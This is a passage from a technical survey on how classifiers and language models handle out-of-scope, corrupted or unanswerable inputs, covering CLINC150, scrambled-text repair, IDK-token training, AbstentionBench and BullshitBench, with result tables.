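A gradient-based search would test the last possibility, and results from other image detectors give reason for caution. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) used gradients to alter unfamiliar images slightly so that they would pass as familiar. Under the strongest attack, standard detectors nearly always ranked the altered images as more familiar than the ordinary ones, and the detector designed to resist such attacks did little better than chance. The comparison is indirect because these detectors compute a score from an existing classifier and have no extra class.

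Nguyen and colleagues also hypothesize that fooling images exist because a classifier divides the whole space of possible images among its classes, so each class receives a region much larger than its training examples fill. An extra class takes over some of that space and leaves the rest with the digits. The search can still move to inputs that neither source described for the ideal classifier would produce, where the training objective doesn't determine the answer. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a model of the images themselves could reject such inputs as improbable, but the generative models of 2015 did not scale to ImageNet.

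An extra class can do better against a more restricted attack. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) trained one on real digits that an attack had altered just enough to cause a misclassification. The retrained network caught most altered digits, even when the attack targeted it directly, and its accuracy on ordinary digits fell by about one percentage point or less. These attacks start from a real digit and follow a fixed procedure, whereas evolution can search the whole space of images. Transfer between attacks was uneven, much as it was for Drop. Training on an attack that changes few pixels also worked against one that changes the whole image, but the reverse hardly worked.

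### Fluent questions with no matching label

A dialogue system usually assigns each request to one of a fixed list of intents, such as transferring money or sending a text message, but people also ask for things that aren't on the list. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset that includes such requests, now known as CLINC150. It has 22,500 requests for 150 intents and 1,200 out-of-scope requests, such as "how are my sports teams doing" and "create a contact labeled mom".

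No available label applies to these requests, although nobody has corrupted them. Their wording is no worse than that of valid requests, so a general signal of error in the encoder's vectors would not help identify them. Whether a request is valid also depends on the system's labels, unlike whether a sentence has been shuffled. If a developer adds an intent for sports results, the first example becomes a valid request.

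Good out-of-scope examples are hard to collect. Larson and colleagues used requests that crowd workers had written for one of the 150 intents but that didn't fit any of them. They also gave workers prompts on other topics, but only about 69% of the resulting requests were out of scope. To keep the data varied, they took no more than four requests from each prompt. The training set has 100 out-of-scope requests and 15,000 in-scope ones, and the test set has 1,000 out-of-scope requests and 4,500 in-scope ones.

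They compared a 151st class for out-of-scope requests with a threshold on the classifier's confidence, then enlarged the extra class to 250 training requests. Each cell of the table gives the accuracy on in-scope requests, followed by recall, the share of out-of-scope requests that the system rejects:

| Classifier | Extra class, 100 requests (%) | Threshold (%) | Extra class, 250 requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
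| BERT | 96.9 / 40.3 | 96.2 / 52.3 | 96.7 / 59.2 |
| Small network on ready-made sentence vectors | 93.5 / 47.4 | 93.4 / 49.1 | 94.1 / 53.9 |
| Rasa, a chatbot platform | 91.5 / 45.3 | 90.9 / 31.2 | 90.9 / 66.0 |
| Linear classifier on word counts | 91.0 / 14.5 | 88.2 / 18.0 | 90.1 / 29.8 |

With 100 training requests, the threshold had higher recall than the extra class for six of the seven classifiers in the study, the opposite of the result on MNLI. One reason is probably that the training data had only one invalid example for every 150 valid ones, while the NLI model had up to 4.5 for every valid one. An ideal classifier trained on this data would reject a request with a fairly clear best label ($m = 0.9$) only if the out-of-scope source were more than 135 times as likely as the in-scope source to produce it.

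The comparison is also biased towards the threshold, because Larson and colleagues tuned it on validation data that included out-of-scope requests but left the extra class at its default setting. Adding about 3.5 to the extra class's logit would have adjusted it to the test set, which has only 4.5 ordinary requests for each out-of-scope one. This would have reduced in-scope accuracy somewhat but required no new data.

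### More out-of-scope requests or fewer ordinary ones

With 150 more out-of-scope training requests, BERT caught 189 more of the 1,000 out-of-scope test requests and correctly labelled only about nine fewer of the 4,500 ordinary ones. Larson and colleagues attribute such gains to the larger share of out-of-scope requests in the training data, because out-of-scope recall also usually rose when they cut the ordinary training data instead.

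For BERT, the variety of out-of-scope training requests seems to matter more than their share of the data, as 100 requests can illustrate only a few of the things a user might want. Halving the ordinary data gives one out-of-scope request for every 75 ordinary ones, close to the one for every 60 obtained by enlarging the extra class from 100 requests to 250. But halving the data raised BERT's recall only from 40.3% to 40.9%, while enlarging the class raised it to 59.2%. The other six classifiers also did better with the enlarged class than with the halved data.

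Easy examples were a poor substitute for real out-of-scope requests. In another experiment, Larson and colleagues placed a separate filter in front of the intent classifier. They trained one version on 1,000 ordinary requests and the 250 out-of-scope ones, and another on all the ordinary requests and an out-of-scope set enlarged with 14,750 Wikipedia sentences. BERT's recall was 46.5% with the smaller training set and 40.4% with the larger one. Some weaker classifiers benefited from the Wikipedia text, but BERT may have learned only to distinguish encyclopaedia text from requests. *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training* (2021) fills the extra class with artificial outliers built in the encoder's feature space, along with other outliers, to try to avoid the collection problem.

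Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding*, argue that rejection and classification should be separate steps, because an out-of-scope label works less well as the number of intents grows. Their evidence is that every method scored lower when more of the intents were known. However, they create out-of-scope requests by withholding intents, so when more intents are known, there are fewer requests to reject. This can lower their F1 score (which combines precision and recall) even if the detector hasn't changed. The filters of Larson and colleagues don't support separation either, since BERT with a single extra class did better on the same 250 requests.

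### The same dataset in 2026

Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, repeated the test with RoBERTa-base and the 250 out-of-scope training requests. They also gave the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 the list of intents and allowed it to answer "oos", without any training examples:

| Model | In-scope accuracy (%) | Out-of-scope recall (%) | Ordinary requests rejected (%) |
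|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa with an extra class | 96.0 | 58.1 | 0.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.2 | 85.6 | 3.5 |

The last column is calculated from the reported recall and F1 scores. RoBERTa's recall is close to the 59.2% reported for BERT in 2019, so low recall was not specific to one encoder. RoBERTa missed more than two fifths of the out-of-scope requests but rejected only about 11 of 4,500 ordinary ones, which suggests that it could reject more requests and still wrongly reject few ordinary ones.

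The language model can compare a request with the meaning of each intent's name, so it doesn't need examples of everything users might ask for. But this is only one model, and its training data may have included the test requests, since CLINC150 has been public since 2019. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) cites 2024 studies in which language models without additional training had difficulty with out-of-scope requests.

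Claude Haiku's higher recall comes with many more false rejections. If one request in 100 were out of scope, about 20% of Claude Haiku's rejections would be correct, compared with about 71% of RoBERTa's. Larson and colleagues consider a false rejection the milder error, because a missed out-of-scope request gets a completely wrong response.

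## Language models that repair corrupted input

A scrambled sentence should be labelled invalid only if its meaning can't be recovered, which depends partly on the reader. As early as 2023, GPT-4 could restore sentences with the letters of every word in random order. A model that can do this may be right to answer an input that a weaker model should reject. It must still recognise the inputs it can't restore, and language models tested between 2024 and 2026 were unreliable at this.

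### Scrambled letters

In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) scrambled the letters of each word in short news passages, so that a sentence about a golf tournament began "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs". They asked several models to restore the text and measured the edit distance, the number of single-character changes that separate two texts. GPT-4 reduced the distance to the original by 95%. It probably hadn't memorised the passages, because the news was from March to August 2023.

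In a second test, the models answered questions about the scrambled passages. Some questions can be answered from general knowledge or the answer choices, so Cao and colleagues also replaced the letters with random ones, which left nothing to restore. They then calculated how much of the benefit of an intact passage survived scrambling:

$$\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{scrambled}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{random}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{intact}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{random}}}$$

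GPT-4's result was 87.8%. For example, if its accuracy had been 95% with intact passages and 45% with random letters, this result would mean 88.9% accuracy with scrambled passages. Weaker models lost much more. On maths word problems, scrambling the question but leaving the numerals intact lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 66.9% to 64.2% and GPT-3.5-turbo's from 52.8% to 29.9%.

The experiment shows that text can look like gibberish and still have a recoverable meaning. The words in these passages stayed in the right order, so GPT-4 could use context to work out whether "wno" meant "won", "own" or "now". Shuffle keeps the words intact but scrambles their order, so the experiment doesn't show how well GPT-4 would restore a shuffled hypothesis.

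### One pair to answer and one to reject

For NLI, a model needs to recover only the label, and several possible originals may share it. Let $h'$ be the corrupted hypothesis and $h$ a possible original. The best achievable chance of giving the original label is

$$m = \max_y \sum_h P(h\,|\,h',\text{premise})\;P(y\,|\,h,\text{premise})$$

The shuffled hypothesis "outdoors animals are there" could originally have been "There are animals outdoors" or "Outdoors there are animals". The premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails both, so $m$ is close to 1, and rejecting the pair would discard a correct answer of "entailment".

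CopyOne might replace the hypothesis with the single word "field". If it does so for all three SNLI hypotheses written for a caption, it produces three identical pairs whose original labels were entailment, neutral and contradiction. Then $m$ is one third, however capable the model, and rejection is the better response. (This leaves aside the earlier argument that a bare noun can count as entailed.)

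Deletion sometimes leaves enough of a sentence to infer the label, but not always. "Animals outdoors" still points to entailment, whereas "the dogs are" could be what remains of "the dogs are outside", "the dogs are chasing a rabbit" or "the dogs are asleep". A single rule for all Drop outputs would therefore be wrong for some of them.

Whether a model should answer also depends on the penalty for mistakes. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores $-w$ and a rejection scores 0, answering has a higher expected score than rejecting when the model's own chance of being right exceeds $w/(1+w)$. This threshold is 0.5 for $w = 1$ and 0.8 for $w = 4$. The model's chance may be well below $m$, and it can differ between models, just as the two experts in the earlier study differed in how many labels they recovered. GPT-4 could therefore be right to answer a scrambled pair that BERT should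 reject.

### What happens inside the model

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, examined how models get from damaged text to a correct answer. They tested five language models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters on science questions, commonsense questions and questions about a passage. Four types of corruption altered between 10% and 100% of the text. At 50%, they had these effects on "Which skin surface will produce the most heat?", the end of a question about rubbing one's hands to warm them:

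| Corruption | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Deletes words | skin will the? |
| Replacement | Overwrites words with common function words | and an and will produce an but of? |
| Spelling | Shuffles the letters inside words | Wihch sikn surface wlil produce the most haet? |
| Distractor | Inserts irrelevant sentences | Dolphins jump water. Monkeys climb. Which skin surface will produce the most heat? |

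Dropout and replacement did the most damage to accuracy, spelling did less and distractors did the least.

Garg and Beck call all four corruptions label-preserving because the correct answer and the answer choices stay the same. Gupta and colleagues would call heavy deletion destructive. "Skin will the?" is no longer a meaningful question, but a model can still make an informed guess from the choices, which are dry palms, wet palms and palms covered with oil or lotion. Some of the answers that Garg and Beck count as successful repairs are probably such guesses.

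Their scoring for the natural-language probes is also lenient. An answer counts as a repair if its word overlap with the correct one, measured by F1, is at least 0.5. "Wet palms" shares one of two words with "dry palms" and scores exactly 0.5, so a wrong answer to the example question would count as a repair. Few questions probably have choices that overlap this much, though.

Garg and Beck used activation patching to find where repair takes place. They ran a model on the corrupted prompt, replaced its internal vectors at some positions with those from the intact prompt, and measured the change in the logit of the correct answer. In early layers, patching the corrupted positions had the largest effect. In later layers, the effect shifted to the uncorrupted positions and finally to the last position, where the model produces its answer. They describe this as a two-phase process in which the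 effects of repair start at the corrupted words and then accumulate elsewhere.

The same general pattern appeared in the language models and in a small network trained on number sequences. In the small network's first layer, patching a corrupted position had about 20 times the effect of patching an uncorrupted one. But part of the shift toward the last position would occur even when a repair failed, because information from every word has to reach that position to influence the answer. The pattern is therefore clearer evidence of where the corruption matters at each stage than of how the model repairs it.

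The small network is better evidence that repair needs no special training. It had ten layers and four million parameters, and it was trained only on intact sequences, such as numbers rising by a constant step. When zeros replaced 10% of the numbers, it still predicted the next one correctly 94.9% of the time. Accuracy fell to 67.0% with 30% zeros and 22.6% with 50%.

### Detecting damage and predicting failure

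Garg and Beck also trained linear probes to predict, before a model generated any text, whether it would fail on a corrupted prompt. The probes used the model's internal vector at the last position of the prompt, taken after the first transformer block. Their mean AUROC was 0.78, so on average they gave a random failure a higher risk score than a random success 78% of the time.

When the probe flagged the riskiest 10% of prompts, between 57.6% and 76.6% of those led to failures. It caught at most a third of all failures, largely because it flagged so few prompts. If 30% of prompts led to failures, even a perfect probe could catch only a third of them by flagging 10%.

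The probe's score of 0.78 may partly reflect how heavily each prompt was corrupted. Garg and Beck pooled prompts with different corruption rates, and heavier corruption causes more failures, so a probe that detected only the amount of corruption would do better than chance. They removed this confound in other analyses by comparing prompts with the same corruption rate. The probe could also have learned which questions are hard if versions of the same question appeared in both its training and test data.

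Detecting the corruption itself was much easier. Separate probes distinguished corrupted prompts from intact ones with an AUC of about 0.96 to 1.00, even in early layers. This is consistent with the error signal that earlier studies found in BERT and RoBERTa. However, a model can have an almost perfect signal that its input is corrupted and still lack a good signal of whether the corruption matters.

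Training with an invalid class teaches a model only to detect corruption. If misspelling were one of the corruptions, a language model trained this way would probably learn to reject "Wihch sikn surface wlil produce the most haet?" Alternatively, corrupted examples could be labeled "invalid" only when the model gets them wrong. In NLI, however, a model can get a scrambled pair right through a shortcut, and the pair would then count as recoverable.

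Training can instead teach a model to answer despite the damage. Garg and Beck fine-tuned the small network to predict the correct numbers from corrupted sequences. After training with half of the numbers corrupted, its accuracy fell to 50% only at 90% corruption, compared with 40% corruption before fine-tuning. Accuracy on intact sequences barely changed, from 99.9% to 99.7%, but it fell to 60.0% when 90% of the numbers were corrupted in training. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on corrupted text also generally helped, by amounts that varied with the task and corruption. This approach makes sense when the answer is still recoverable, but on CopyOne outputs it would only teach a model to guess.

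### A token for "I don't know"

A language model's closest counterpart to an invalid class is an extra token that stands for "I don't know". Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, added such an IDK token to the vocabulary of several models and continued their training on ordinary text. In normal training, the target for the next token is the one that actually follows. Cohen and colleagues moved a share $\lambda$ of that target to the IDK token whenever the model's top prediction was wrong:

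$$\lambda = \Pi\left(1-\frac{p_{\text{correct}}}{p_{\max}}\right)$$

Here $p_{\text{correct}}$ is the probability of the correct token, $p_{\max}$ is the highest probability the model gives to any token, and $\Pi$ is the upper limit on $\lambda$, set to one half. If the model gives the correct token 0.2 and a wrong one 0.6, then $\lambda = 0.5 \times (1 - 1/3) = 0.33$, and the target gives two thirds of the probability to the correct token and one third to IDK. If the correct token already has the highest probability, $\lambda$ is zero, and a further penalty discourages the model from giving any probability to IDK.

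Without the limit and the penalty, training collapsed and the model put most of its probability on IDK for every input. Gupta and colleagues had a similar problem when they used too many gradient-based corruptions. A model can evidently reduce its loss easily by choosing an answer that is never wrong in training.

Precision and recall for Mistral-7B, the largest model in the study, translate into these results per 100 questions on two sets of factual questions:

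| Test and method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, original model | 52.0 | 48.0 | 0 |
| TriviaQA, confidence threshold | 41.1 | 17.3 | 41.6 |
| TriviaQA, IDK token | 52.0 | 19.7 | 28.3 |
| PopQA, original model | 35.5 | 64.5 | 0 |
| PopQA, confidence threshold | 20.6 | 11.3 | 68.1 |
| PopQA, IDK token | 20.5 | 5.7 | 73.8 |

On PopQA, the two methods gave almost the same number of right answers, but the IDK token gave half as many wrong ones. As with the invalid class, training the model to decline worked better than a threshold alone. Cohen and colleagues describe the loss of knowledge as small, which fits the TriviaQA results, but on PopQA the model gave 42% fewer right answers than before.

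The training carried over to new tasks to some extent. The model learned to decline factual questions even though it had seen no questions marked as unanswerable. However, Cohen and colleagues had rephrased the TriviaQA and PopQA questions as sentences to complete, which made them resemble the training text. On a group of multiple-choice and reasoning tests, precision rose from 28.2% to 48.8%, but the share of questions answered correctly fell from 28.2% to 20.8%.

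They did not test corrupted inputs, but the method looks promising for such inputs because its training signal depends on whether the model is wrong, not on whether the text looks damaged. A model trained this way on scrambled text might learn to answer the recoverable cases and decline the rest.

### Questions with missing information

Deleting information from a problem can leave a fluent question. For *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) removed everything before the final question in maths and science problems. A problem about a farmer who sells five of his 12 cows would become "How many are left?" They added other questions that a model should decline to answer directly, such as those with a false premise or no known answer, and tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 on 20 datasets.

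The models did poorly on most kinds of question, and larger ones were hardly better. The share of such questions that models declined fell by 24% on average after additional training for step-by-step reasoning. Scoring was automatic, and the language model that judged whether an answer declined the question agreed with people in 88% of checked cases. The reasoning models often invented the missing information. Their written reasoning contained more expressions of uncertainty than their final answers, which were usually definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models have internal signals of whether a problem is solvable but often fail to decline the unsolvable ones.

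Kirichenko and colleagues also provide some evidence on whether learning to decline one kind of question helps with others. They tested versions of the model Tülu 3 released from successive stages of its training. Training on example responses and human preferences generally made the model better at declining questions, but worse at declining those whose context lacked necessary information. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few such questions. If so, learning to decline other kinds didn't help with this one, although only a new training run with these questions added could confirm that explanation.

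A system prompt describing when to decline helped both ordinary and reasoning models without making them much more likely to decline answerable questions. For NLI, a developer can similarly describe an invalid label in the prompt without collecting any corrupted pairs.

### Confidence when the evidence is gone

*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) shows that models that process video, sound and text are poor at telling recoverable corruption from unrecoverable corruption. The researchers started with a video, a recording and a written description of the same thing, such as a barking dog, and asked a factual question about it. They then replaced one, two or all three with material about something else. Each question had five answer options, including one for declining to answer.

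With two sources replaced, people could nearly always work out the answer from the remaining one. With all three replaced, they declined almost every time. The table shows results for four of the ten models on the artificially generated videos and sounds, without step-by-step reasoning:

| | Declined, two replaced (%) | Declined, three replaced (%) | Confidence, none replaced (%) | Confidence, three replaced (%) |
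|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.2 | 97.6 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 | 20.0 | 59.6 | 99.7 | 96.9 |
| Qwen3o-Instruct | 28.5 | 63.9 | 94.9 | 80.5 |
| Phi-4 | 10.1 | 18.4 | 91.7 | 72.4 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 5.0 | 14.9 | 93.2 | 72.8 |

All four models declined too often when they could still have found the answer and too rarely when they couldn't. Gemini 2.5's confidence fell only from 99.7% to 99.3% with one wrong source, 98.5% with two and 96.9% with three. Its figures use a different scale from the other three models' figures, so only changes within a row are comparable.

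High confidence can be appropriate here, because the average includes cases in which a model correctly declined. VideoLLaMA2 was more clearly overconfident. With all three sources replaced, it chose the right option only 16.1% of the time but had an average confidence of 72.8%. Asking models to reason step by step made most of them more confident, and both Qwen3o models reached 100.0% confidence at every level of corruption. The prompt gave models the option to decline, so the results don't show how far training to decline would carry over.

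### Prompts built on nonsense

Newer models sometimes do better when the words are in order but the request makes no sense. BullshitBench, by Peter Gostev, tests whether a model challenges such a request or accepts its invalid assumptions. According to Arena, a site that compares language models, the test covered more than 80 models from 16 providers. Three language models graded each response as a clear challenge, a partial challenge or an acceptance, and agreed about 80% of the time.

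The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that, before late 2025, models from every provider accepted nonsense at least half the time. Newer Claude models then began to challenge it more than 70% of the time. Progress has been uneven. In May 2026, the project's repository, petergpt's *BullshitBench v2*, listed GPT-5.5 chat as clearly challenging 34 of 100 prompts. It clearly challenged only 8 of the 55 prompts (15%) in the first version of the test, so the rate depends a good deal on the prompts used.

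The benchmark compares finished models without controlling their training data, so it can't show whether training on one kind of nonsense helps with another. *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique* also objects that the scores mix nonsense detection with response style, because they heavily reward an explicit refusal to engage. A model that notices the problem but tries to help anyway may score badly. The results of an NLI model with an invalid class are less ambiguous in this respect, since it can only output a single label for each input.
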